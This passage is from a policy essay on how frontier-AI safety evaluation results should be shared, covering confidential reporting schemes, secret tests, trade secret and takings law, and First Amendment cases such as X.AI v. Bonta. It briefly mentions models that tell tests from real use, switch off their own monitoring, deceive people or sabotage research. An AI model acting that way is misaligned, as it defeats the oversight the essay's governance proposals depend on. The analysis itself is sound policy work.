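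Test questions can leak even if nobody publishes them. An evaluator who tests a model over the internet sends every question to the developer's computers, which may record it. Bucknall and colleagues give this as one reason OpenAI's o3 was tested only on a "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, while the organisers held back their most closely guarded questions.

Published results can also speed up rival developers. If a company reports that a particular set of tools doubled its model's hacking score, competitors can copy the tools. Even a score published without the method may persuade investors that an ability is within reach. People who fear a race between companies or countries therefore have a reason to restrict even results that would be useless to a criminal.

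### Who would receive what

Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, propose a system with three kinds of recipient:

| Information | Government | Other participating developers | Independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment: training runs, data, computing power, current and planned uses | Yes | No | No |
| Risks and harms: safety evaluation results, incidents, near misses, evidence of dangerous abilities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
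| Mitigations: safeguards, monitoring, security, screening of staff and customers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The proposal doesn't include the general public among the recipients, although companies can still publish system cards. A developer receives other companies' information only if it contributes its own, which gives it a reason to join and prevents free riding. The experts, who come from universities and civil society, must be able to keep information secure, know a subject that officials don't know well enough, and be good at spotting how someone could abuse a system. They also advise the government on what to ask for.

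For biology, only the government would receive the list of biological data used in training and the general tests of the model's scientific skill. All three groups would receive the results of tests for weapons-related abilities, including how much the model adds to existing methods. The more alarming results would go to more people, which seems backwards if the aim is to contain hazardous information. Kolt and colleagues chose this design because they mainly want to restrict commercially sensitive information, and they want developers to learn about one another's risks. It therefore does little to stop a rival from learning that a dangerous ability is achievable.

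They do suggest ways to limit disclosure. A developer could report dangerous abilities to only some government agencies and remove its name from reports to competitors and experts. But they accept that the categories of information overlap. For example, a technique for making a model follow instructions is a safeguard but may also make the model more capable, and they don't settle who should hear about it.

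*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a simpler arrangement, in which each national government keeps a register of frontier models. Developers would register each model before deployment, submit the methods and results of their evaluations, and confirm or update the entry twice a year. The government would keep the register "pragmatically confidential" and fine companies that did not comply. Businesses would have to check that any frontier model they used was registered. They would then know that officials had its evaluation results, but would not see the results themselves.

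### What governments have built

Government testers in Britain and the United States already work partly this way, using models that companies share voluntarily. When Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into the institute's simulated network, the public learned how capable the model was but not how to repeat the attack on a real company.

The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has a weaker legal basis. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, Congress had not formally authorised it by June 2026. A draft bill published that month would do so and authorise $100 million a year for three years.

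The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave intelligence and security agencies a larger role in assessing AI models. Agencies had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

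The agencies also had to design a voluntary scheme in which a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Officials who use the model must follow confidentiality and nondisclosure rules. The agencies may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order doesn't require them to tell the public anything. It also rules out using the scheme as a basis for compulsory licensing.

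The order also shows what officials could do with confidential results. It created a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can find software flaws, confirm they are real and coordinate repairs. If a model discovers hundreds of flaws, this arrangement could get the worst ones fixed before criminals learn of them. But the order covers only cyber abilities, and a developer can decline to take part. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, said the same day that the order's "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (*Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026).

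On 10 November, Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make access compulsory. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA their most powerful models, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. They would do this before the first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons, a list that does not include loss of control.

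The NSA would have 30 days for its review and could extend it by another 30. The company would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but it could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This rule would protect developers from indefinite delay, but a dangerous model could be deployed because an overworked agency hadn't finished reviewing it. In mid-November the bill was before two House committees.

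The bill would give officials much more than the confidential filings under California's SB 53, which cover only a model's use inside the company. It would also let officials influence whether a model is released, whereas Kolt and colleagues mainly want to inform them.

### Secret questions, public design

If officials keep a test secret, outsiders need another way to judge its quality. Truong and colleagues propose that evaluators keep a test's content private, including the questions and answer key, but publish its design. The design covers what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that its scores do measure it.

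The SAT, an American university admissions test, already works roughly this way. The College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict students' later grades. The US standards agency, NIST, similarly tests face recognition software on images the vendors have never seen, then publishes error rates and analyses of which groups the software misidentifies more often.

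An evaluator could keep a biology test secret but publish who wrote the questions, which skills they cover, and how people with different training performed. Suppose trained biologists average 85% and novices average 20%. A model that scores 80% has then done something most novices can't do. If the biologists had averaged 55% and the novices 50%, the test would barely distinguish the two groups, and the model's score would mean little. Outsiders could work this out without seeing the questions. They would learn more if the evaluator also showed that people with high scores did better at harmless laboratory tasks.

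Outsiders must also know that the evaluator tested the model the company sells. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identification code, which would let readers match the tested model to the released one without learning how the company built it. Reviewers with security clearance could inspect the secret test questions and report publicly whether the questions fit the published description.

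Every test run may expose the questions to the developer, so Truong and colleagues recommend replacing them regularly or generating new ones. The method also needs an evaluator that people can trust. Scale AI runs private AI leaderboards but also supplies training data to model developers, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a client's model scored well because it was better or because its training data resembled the test. NIST has no comparable commercial interest.

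A public design should also cover which results the evaluator will release. Truong and colleagues cite a report that Meta tried 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers, and published only the strongest result. A developer could similarly test several versions of a model for dangerous capabilities and publish only the results of the one that looked least capable.

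Evaluators disagree about how much of the design they can safely publish. Bucknall and colleagues warn that evaluators may need to hide their methods and measures as well, because a developer who knows the measure can build a model to satisfy it. Truong and colleagues are unclear, because they class the rules for scoring answers as private but elsewhere ask evaluators to publish their scoring criteria. A reasonable compromise would be to publish what counts as a dangerous level of skill and withhold the exact marking scheme.

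### Christiano's case for sharing

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that sharing information about what AI systems can do reduces risk on balance, even if it speeds up AI development. He was writing mainly about AI agents and the danger of AI systems taking control from humans. He reasoned that when people underestimate a model, its developer may spend too little on protecting it from theft, legislators may see no reason to act, and even careful testers may wrongly assume that the model can't tell a test from real use.

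He then argued that publication informs cautious people more than it helps those in a hurry. Engineers who work with these models every day already have a good sense of their abilities, while officials and outside researchers depend on written results. The companies pushing hardest are also short of chips and trained staff, so more enthusiasm speeds them up only a little.

Christiano also doubted that a small acceleration does much harm. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow later progress by half a day, because researchers would already have made the easy improvements. He also guessed that a day of preparation is worth at least twice as much once AI systems are very powerful, because researchers can then study the real dangers and governments pay more attention. On these figures, the half day gained later makes up for the day lost now, so the acceleration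 does no net harm. He roughly estimated that the benefits of sharing information about abilities were five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress, but he called this a "wild guess".

The argument about lost and regained time has probably weakened, because it relied on agents being a neglected field with easy improvements left, and companies now invest heavily in them. Other researchers also doubted his claim that better agents would make AI safer because they would work in steps humans could follow. But one of them still thought sharing information about abilities was good overall. The point about underestimation doesn't depend on how companies build agents and remains the best reply to the fear of helping rivals.

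Christiano's argument is a much weaker reply to the fear of misuse. A legislator might act on learning that a model can help with a weapon, but doesn't need to see the testers' questions. The argument therefore supports publishing scores, and any harmless methods behind them, more than publishing everything.

One researcher who largely agreed with Christiano worried that companies would compete for the highest score on a danger test to show off their models. He suggested publishing only the best result on each task among all the models tested. The public would then know what AI can do without learning which company was ahead. But customers and regulators couldn't tell which model was dangerous.

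### Too few officials, and nobody to check them

Restricted reporting works only if the recipients can understand what they receive. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing systems, mostly American, in industries including aviation, finance and medical software. Public bodies were more involved where the information was sensitive, companies' claims were costly to check, the risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. All four conditions hold for frontier AI, so the researchers recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings.

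Reporting only to governments and vetted experts requires enough qualified staff to review the reports. As a rough first approximation, Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff, though they did not measure whether the nine systems they examined prevented harm. Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, but he also questions whether the federal cybersecurity agency has enough staff for its own work. If nobody at an agency is free to read a confidential report, any warning in it will be missed, whereas an academic or a rival company might have noticed the problem if the report had been published.

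Under a voluntary scheme, officials depend on companies for access, just as outside evaluators do. Even under a compulsory scheme, the company controls much of the evidence, including the records of its own tests. Bucknall and colleagues note that a developer may have commercial reasons to submit one version of a model for testing and sell another.

The most serious objection is that the public can't check what officials do with secret results. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes how the federal government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls on Anthropic, and a legal technology company sued. By the end of June, the Commerce Department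 had withdrawn the controls but reserved the right to reconsider.

That dispute was more about legal authority than test results. But if officials justified a similar order with a classified score, the company's customers could not tell a sound decision from an arbitrary one. Officials could also ignore a serious warning, which might do more harm because nobody outside would know there was anything to complain about.

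Kolt and colleagues list misuse by the intended recipients among the hazards of reporting. The NSA, for example, breaks into foreign networks, so it could be tempted to exploit a flaw that a model had found instead of telling the software's maker. Legislators and inspectors with security clearance could watch for such conduct, and a law could require officials to publish a summary of each review with their reasons. Neither measure would require anyone to publish hazardous details.

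### What each side would still publish

Few people on either side want to publish everything or nothing. The table gives the most consistent version of each position.

| Result | Restricted reporting | Wider publication |
|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone tested the model, and the verdict | Public | Public |
| Scores for dangerous abilities | A broad level for the public; exact scores for officials and experts | Public, with the uncertainty |
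| How testers drew out the abilities | Officials and experts | Public, unless the method would help someone do harm |
| Weapons questions, working jailbreaks and unrepaired flaws | Officials and the few experts who need them | The same, until the danger has passed |
| Signs that a model deceives people or evades control | A summary for the public | Public, with tasks and transcripts where possible |

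The two sides mostly agree about weapons questions and unrepaired flaws, where the case for secrecy is very strong. They disagree more about exact scores. Criminals can rarely learn how to do anything from a score, and without it outsiders can't see how close a model came to a threshold or whether the next version is more dangerous. The case for keeping scores secret therefore rests mainly on the fear of speeding up rivals, and Christiano's reply is most persuasive on that point.

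Secrecy is hardest to justify for tests of deception and loss of control. A finding that a model switched off its own monitoring would give almost no help to someone trying to build a weapon, but researchers at other companies could use it to check their own models for the same behaviour. Publishing the exact tasks could spoil the test, but evaluators can describe the behaviour and withhold some of the tasks.

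## The case for leaving publication to the companies

Restricted reporting changes who receives the results, but companies must still hand over what the law requires. Some companies and business groups would let developers decide what to disclose. They argue that developers already publish a good deal, that safety testing is too new for fixed rules, and that a legal requirement costs money, reveals company secrets and makes companies speak against their will.

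xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has taken these arguments furthest, though in a lawsuit about training data rather than safety tests. A press report that SoylentNews reposted quotes its complaint, which warns that disclosure could be "economically devastating" and reduce "the value of xAI's trade secrets to zero". The complaint adds that the disclosures "cannot possibly be helpful to consumers". The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups have made the free speech argument against California's climate disclosure laws.

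Other AI developers object less to publication itself. In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would have spared the company duplicate rules without ending publication. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a month later.

### Voluntary reports, young methods and cost

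A law may be unnecessary if companies publish anyway. Hattingh (2025) wrote in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* that bills in four states would codify a practice most frontier developers had already adopted, "with notable exceptions". Even xAI issued a model card for Grok 4.1 in November 2025 and a safety framework in December. Defenders of voluntary publication can also argue that a company facing penalties will let its lawyers delete anything doubtful, making its model cards less candid.

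The exceptions weaken this argument. Google and OpenAI both released models without safety reports in 2025, and under a voluntary system a company can stop publishing as soon as its results become awkward. Readers can't infer bad results from silence either, because a company that publishes nothing may not have tested. The worry that lawyers would make mandatory reports vaguer is more serious, since a vague sentence is harder to call misleading than a precise one. But SB 53 protects reasonable statements made in good faith, and Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1, published eight months after the act took effect, still ran to more than 200 pages.

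Defenders of voluntary practice also have good evidence that the methods are immature. Anthropic called its own test of manipulation inconclusive, and OpenAI had to correct scores in the Astra card. A legislature that mandated a specific test in 2024 might have chosen a multiple-choice test of hazardous chemistry. GPT-4o and o1 scored about the same on that test, although o1 refused dangerous requests far more often. Every developer would have had to keep running the test and publishing the results until the legislature amended the statute.

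This is a strong argument against writing particular tests into a statute, which no American state has done, but a much weaker one against publication. Some facts about a test don't go out of date, such as the model version, the number of tasks and the uncertainty in the score. A law can require companies to publish these facts for whatever tests they choose, and New York's office could add this requirement by rule. Immature methods also leave more mistakes for outsiders to find. Legislators or reporters may still treat a shaky score as settled, but the company can publish an explanation beside it.

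The burden of writing a report depends on its detail and the size of the company. If ten people earning $500,000 a year spent six weeks on one, it would cost about $580,000. That is 0.12% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, but 12% for a company with revenue of $5 million. The American laws excuse the smaller company from summarising its tests. Costs would rise steeply if a law required companies to publish every transcript, because staff would have to check each one for secrets and hazardous details.

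The claim that disclosure is ruinous is also hard to reconcile with the claim that companies already publish. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic posted, without apparent difficulty, the kind of training data summaries that xAI was fighting. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief against xAI with a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups, cites a news report that valued the merger of xAI and SpaceX at $1.25 trillion. A company of that size can afford to write a summary. xAI's stronger complaint is that the summary might help its rivals.

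### What could be a trade secret

Information can be a trade secret if its owner keeps it secret, the public doesn't already know it, and it has commercial value because competitors don't know it. Hattingh explains that trade secrets can include research ideas, the amount of computing power used, and knowledge of what does not work, as well as model weights. Companies in other industries have claimed trade secret protection for fracking chemicals, cigarette ingredients and workforce diversity figures.

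The parts of an evaluation report differ greatly in how well they fit this definition:

| Part of the report | Could it be a trade secret? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New testing or elicitation methods | Often | A rival could copy a cheaper test, or use the same tools to get more out of its own model |
| Training details | Often | They can show which data or techniques produced an ability |
| Tasks taken from the company's own work | Often | The 41 bugs in OpenAI's debugging test come from its own experiments |
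| Scores for an unreleased model | Sometimes | A rival learns that an ability is within reach |
| Scores for a released model | Hardly ever | Customers can test the model themselves |
| The verdict against the company's threshold | Hardly ever | It contains nothing for a rival to copy |

Hattingh notes that merely having achieved a capability could be a developer's trade secret. That claim is plausible before a launch but much weaker afterwards, when rivals can buy access to the model. Scores for a version without safeguards are an intermediate case, since customers can't normally test that version.

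xAI's argument about datasets shows what a real secret looks like. The company said that if OpenAI discovered an important dataset that xAI was using, OpenAI would "almost certainly" acquire it too. A rival that reads GPT-6 Astra's debugging score has nothing comparable to acquire. A bad safety score may cost the company sales, but mainly because customers dislike the result, and trade secret law exists to protect a company from competitors who would use its information.

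### Redactions and who checks them

SB 53 lets a developer redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it in the published version, as far as the need for secrecy allows, and must keep the unredacted text for five years. New York's act takes the same approach.

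Hattingh, who studied draft bills from California, New York, Michigan and Illinois in 2025, identified two problems with clauses that let companies redact secrets. First, readers may need a genuine secret to judge a test result. He imagines a new and very efficient safety test that competitors could reconstruct if they knew its basic premise. The developer could lawfully redact the whole procedure, leaving readers unable to judge the result. Second, a company may claim secrecy for information that doesn't qualify, because nobody tests the claim unless it reaches a court.

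SB 53 has no procedure for challenging a redaction. The Attorney General could presumably sue over an unnecessary one, but would first have to suspect that something important was missing. Developers seldom need to redact anything under the present law, though, because they only have to publish summaries and can omit a secret without marking the omission. Redaction disputes would matter much more if a state required companies to publish their methods in full.

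Hattingh's main proposal is a public-interest exception. A company could not use trade secrecy to withhold information that the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how the company manages them. It could still withhold that information for other reasons, such as national security. The exception would not cover secrets that matter only to competitors, and a statute could explicitly keep model weights exempt from disclosure.

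To enforce it, he also proposes that the developer send its redactions and reasons to the attorney general for review. If the attorney general disagreed, the developer could argue its case or suggest another way to inform the public, and would then publish an updated version. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals similarly let officials challenge a company's claim of secrecy and let members of the public petition for a challenge. California already denies trade secret protection to certain health and safety data.

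Companies can fairly object that nobody knows in advance what it takes to be "reasonably" informed, and that giving rivals new test methods for free would discourage companies from inventing them. Hattingh replies that the developer would still make the first decision and could look for wording that protected the secret. In his example of the efficient test, the company might publish how often the test had given the right answer on models with known abilities, and show the procedure only to officials. This would give readers some reason to trust the result. If no such compromise worked, the exception would put the public's need ahead of the company's profit, which seems right for a result about weapons but excessive for one about office work.

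### *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* and the Takings Clause

A company forced to publish a trade secret could also claim compensation. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it, and American courts treat trade secrets as property. Publication destroys a secret's commercial value, so a law that requires it can amount to a taking.

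The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto, a chemical company, had to give the Environmental Protection Agency research data to sell its pesticides. From 1972, federal law let the company mark data as trade secrets and guaranteed their confidentiality. Congress changed the law in 1978 so that the agency could disclose health and safety data. The Supreme Court held that disclosing trade secrets submitted under the guarantee would be a taking, because Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" that they would stay secret. Disclosing data submitted after the change would not be a taking, because Monsanto no longer had that expectation.

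The Court left the law in force because Monsanto could sue the federal government for compensation. Hattingh is mistaken in writing that the Court struck down part of it. A state that offers compensation may therefore be able to publish an AI company's secret even if doing so is a taking.

A later case went further in the companies' favour. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a law that would have let a state publish the ingredients of tobacco products where this could reduce risks to public health. No official had promised Philip Morris secrecy, but the court inferred a reasonable expectation of it from the long American practice of letting tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret.

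Hattingh fears that unqualified redaction clauses will create the same expectation among AI developers. A developer might test a model in 2027 and redact its method, as SB 53 allows, and California might then repeal the trade secret clause in 2029. If the new law required the full text of the 2027 report, the developer's claim would resemble Monsanto's for the years covered by the government's promise of secrecy. The claim would be much weaker if the new law covered only later tests. A public-interest exception written now would weaken both claims, because no company could say that the state had promised it complete secrecy.

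States might also avoid a taking by making publication a condition of receiving a benefit, such as protection from some lawsuits. Hattingh suggests that permission to take part in a market might count as such a benefit. Relying on that argument seems risky, because in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) the Supreme Court refused to treat the sale of raisins as a special benefit that the government could grant in exchange for property.

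The takings argument applies only to genuine trade secrets. It could be strong against a duty to publish methods or training details, but it has little force when the duty covers only the scores and verdicts of released models. Developers also have little basis for a takings complaint against SB 53, because its redaction clause lets them withhold trade secrets.

### Three standards for compelled speech

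A company can object to publishing a score even if the score is no secret, because a law that makes it publish anything compels speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that American courts judge such laws by one of three standards:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the usual standard for a law that dictates what a speaker must say. The state must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and laws rarely survive.
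- ***Central Hudson*** review takes its name from a 1980 case about an electricity company's advertising and applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and must not be more extensive than necessary. Lawyers also call this intermediate scrutiny.
- ***Zauderer*** review comes from a 1985 case about a lawyer whose advertisements didn't warn clients that they might owe costs. It covers commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". The duty must be reasonably related to a substantial interest and must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome. Most laws survive it.

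Courts used to apply *Zauderer* to most factual disclosures by businesses. They have become less predictable since 2018, when the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required crisis pregnancy centres to tell clients about services including abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because abortion is a controversial topic.

Lower courts have since found controversy in scientific questions too. Courts have struck down cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate and for acrylamide, a chemical found in some foods, reasoning that scientists disagreed about the danger. However, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a notice about mobile phone radiation in 2019. An AI developer could cite the cancer-warning cases if a state made it warn the public that its model might cause a catastrophe.

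Two Ninth Circuit rulings on internet companies involve laws more like SB 53. One blocked a law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech, misinformation and other categories chosen by the state. The judges suggested that a state could require companies to publish their existing policies, but not to give opinions on disputed subjects. The other blocked a law that made online services report their products' risks to children and the steps they took to reduce them. The court held that this required businesses "to opine on" risk. SB 53 also requires companies to report risks and the steps they take to reduce them.

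### *X.AI v. Bonta*

The first major test of an AI disclosure law concerns California's AB 2013, which has applied since January 2026. The law covers training data and does not require safety tests. Developers of generative AI must post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets that addresses twelve topics. These include the sources or owners of the data, the approximate number of data points, whether any of the data are copyrighted or personal, how the developer cleaned the data, and whether it used synthetic (computer-generated) data.

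xAI sued Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, in a federal court in the state as the law took effect. It claimed that the law compelled speech, took its trade secrets without compensation and was too vague. It asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it during the lawsuit. To get one, it had to show that it would probably win.

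Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reproduces much of his reasoning on speech. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. A customer might want to know whether a developer trained its model on certain medical data. xAI argued that the state really wanted to influence the political slant of its models, but the judge found nothing in the statute to support this. The language xAI quoted about bias came from a trade union federation that supported the bill.

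Bernal then chose the *Central Hudson* standard. He was inclined to think that the summaries were factual and uncontroversial, but he noted that the Supreme Court had seldom used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. He rejected the idea that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. Evidence might still show that they were of little use or that the law demanded more than it needed to. He therefore saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, but that was not enough for an injunction.

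The other two claims failed. The judge accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but xAI had offered "frequent abstractions and hypotheticals" instead of showing how its own data differed from its competitors'. He also found the law probably clear enough, because it follows the loose term "high-level summary" with a precise list of topics. SB 53 is easier to challenge as vague, since it lists what a developer must summarise but not what each summary must contain, though developers have little reason to object if one sentence is enough to comply.

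xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The brief by Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sets out and disputes its main arguments:

| xAI's argument | Its opponents' reply |
|---|---|
| Commercial speech means only speech that proposes a sale | The Ninth Circuit has long included product information that the law compels, such as ingredient lists |
| xAI has no economic motive to publish the summaries | Tobacco companies have no such motive to publish health warnings either |
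| An earlier ruling for the state, on drug prices, concerned reports to a government agency | The agency publishes those reports, except for trade secrets |
| *Zauderer* applies only to misleading advertising | The Ninth Circuit expressly rejected this view in the mobile phone case |

The nonprofit's replies on precedent look strong in the Ninth Circuit, but the Supreme Court could change the rules. Drug companies had a request for a stay in the drug price case pending at the Supreme Court when the nonprofit filed its brief in July 2026. *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* (Weld, 2026) reports that California's own brief said AB 2013 advances "an important governmental interest" in transparency.

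Three appeal judges heard the case on 18 November. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reported that they appeared sceptical of xAI and cited recent rulings on drug prices and climate change. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Even a clear win for California would settle only whether the state can enforce the law while the lawsuit continues.

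### Emissions figures and climate forecasts

The climate ruling is more relevant to safety results than the training data case, because it separates measurements from judgements about risk. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, decided on 9 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit considered two California laws. SB 253, which is unrelated to SB 53, requires large companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires them to report how climate change might affect their business.

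The Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report figures for their own emissions and for the energy they buy. Jones Day's *For California Climate Disclosure Laws, Ninth Circuit Draws The Line* (2026) explains that the majority saw these as standardised numbers closely enough connected to a company's operations and to investors' decisions. The figures were commercial speech, and the requirement to report them passed intermediate scrutiny.

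The Ninth Circuit found that the duty to report emissions by suppliers and customers probably violated the First Amendment because it concerned other people's conduct. Companies would also have to rely on others' data or rough estimates. The court ruled against SB 261's risk reports too. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) describes how the court objected to predictions about uncertain events, such as future laws and lawsuits, and to value-laden judgements on a politically contested subject. The court applied strict scrutiny and held that California could have encouraged voluntary disclosure or regulated emissions directly.

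That last point helps the companies' case, because a developer could call voluntary system cards a less restrictive alternative to SB 53. California could respond by citing the missing reports of 2025 and the finding of inconsistent reporting in SB 53's preamble. It would need such evidence, because in *Sanchez* it also claimed to be preventing misleading speech, and the court rejected the claim for lack of proof. Developers have reason to be wary of the court's other alternative, since direct regulation of dangerous models would restrict them far more than a duty to publish.

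The ruling is preliminary and was not unanimous. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) reports that one of the three judges, Judge Bennett, would have blocked all of SB 253. He reasoned that information about a company does not become commercial speech merely because investors might find it useful.

### A test score and a judgement of catastrophic risk

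After a biological weapons test, a state could require the developer to publish either the number of tasks and the share its model solved, or how likely the model is to contribute to a catastrophe. No court has ruled on either requirement, so the predictions below are inferences from cases about other products.

| Standard | Duty to publish the score | Duty to publish the judgement |
|---|---|---|
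| Strict scrutiny | Would probably fail, because the state could run tests itself or encourage voluntary publication | Would very probably fail, as SB 261 did |
| *Central Hudson* | Would probably survive if the state asked for no more than readers need | Uncertain, because a disputed estimate is less clearly useful to customers or investors |
| *Zauderer* | Would probably survive, since the score is a fact and the company can explain it | Would probably not qualify, because experts disagree about such forecasts |

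The score should also get a more lenient standard than the judgement, because it resembles a company's own emissions figure, while the judgement resembles a climate forecast. A developer might reply that a true score can still mislead, for example if the test was too easy. The nonprofit's answer about training data also applies here, because the company writes its own disclosure and can add whatever context it likes.

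A state would find it harder to connect the score with a sale. The public-good argument is strongest for tests of dangers to strangers, but those results may be the hardest to classify as commercial speech, because few people choose a chatbot by its score on a weapons test. *Sanchez* offers a way round this problem. The court accepted a company's emissions figures because investors use them, even though emissions harm strangers more than investors. Similarly, a business that builds its products on a model has reason to want to know whether the model attacks third parties, since the business could face lawsuits. This argument would fail if a higher court adopted Judge Bennett's reasoning.

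SB 53 falls between the two duties. It requires summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, which involve judgement, but the developer makes those judgements under its own framework and describes them in its own words. California can compare this to requiring social media companies to publish their existing policies, which the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would allow. A challenger can reply that the state requires the developer to write the framework, lists the topics it must cover and defines catastrophic risk. California's position looks stronger for test results than for the assessments based on them.

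### The safest and the most exposed duties

A duty to publish plain facts about testing looks safest. These could include the model version, the number of tasks, the score and whether outsiders took part. Such facts are rarely trade secrets once the model is on sale, and they come closest to the emissions figures that survived. Sokhansanj and Arnold similarly advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgements, connect them to the product, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue.

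Confidential reports to officials, such as SB 53's summaries on internal use, also look fairly safe from legal challenge. They keep secrets from competitors, and xAI itself distinguishes reports to a government from public disclosure in its argument on appeal, so it can't easily attack both requirements in the same way.

Several possible duties are much more exposed:

- A warning in the state's own words that a model could cause a catastrophe would invite comparison with the cancer warnings for glyphosate.
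- A published estimate of the probability of catastrophe would resemble the reports that SB 261 required.
- A duty to report how customers' own products misuse the model would resemble the duty to report suppliers' and customers' emissions.
- A duty to publish full methods and training details without redactions would invite a takings claim.

After *Sanchez*, a lower court must decide whether it can separate the unconstitutional part of SB 253 from the rest. If it can't, California will probably lose the emissions figures too, even though the appeal court allowed them. SB 253 has a clause saying that the rest should stand if one part falls. An AI law with a similar clause, and with separate sections requiring companies to publish scores and forecasts, would have a better chance of keeping the scores if a court blocked the forecasts.

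## The view that publication is too weak a duty

Some critics of compulsory publication say it demands too little of developers. Under the American laws, a developer can publish an alarming test result and release the model the same day, if its own safety framework allows this. It can also use a dangerous model inside the company for months before it has to publish anything. These critics want rules that apply before release, outsiders who can check a company's results, and someone with the power to stop a model that fails.

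### Danger before release

The three state laws require a public report when a company deploys a model. This timing is convenient for companies, which already test their models and write system cards before a launch. But a developer's own staff use a model for months before customers do. In that time, thieves could steal its weights, and the model could sabotage the company's research or attack other people's computers.

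The gap between the models described in public reports and the most capable models would widen if AI began to speed up AI research. A company might keep its best model for its own researchers and sell a weaker one. The newest public report would then describe a model much less capable than the one that posed the greatest danger.

A launch deadline can also make the tests worse. Launches are complicated and competitors are close behind, so staff will finish whatever the law requires by the launch date, even if they do it badly. Safety researchers may drop a careful study to complete a hurried one. Employees may come to assume that a model is safe as long as it stays inside the company. And if a company has to publish results only when it releases a model, it has some reason to delay release and keep using the model privately.

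Alternatively, companies could report on a fixed schedule. Suppose a company starts using a new model internally on 10 January and releases it on 10 June. A report at release would reach the public after five months, while a quarterly report could reach it on 31 March, after less than three. The states will already receive confidential quarterly summaries on internal use, so the main change would be to publish some of that information. To limit the burden, a law could cover only unreleased models that are clearly more capable than anything on sale and that the company has used for longer than a set period. It could also let companies delay a report by a few months to avoid revealing an upcoming product.

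Even a quarterly report usually arrives after the company has started using the model. Supporters of quarterly reporting accept this because results from one model give some warning about the next. If progress is gradual, and a company builds safeguards strong enough for the models it expects over the next six months, a late report does little harm. That safety margin would disappear if progress sped up sharply.

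On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed an earlier deadline. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he wants the law to require a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally. This would close the gap, but it would also give staff a new deadline to rush to meet.

### The Hugging Face attack

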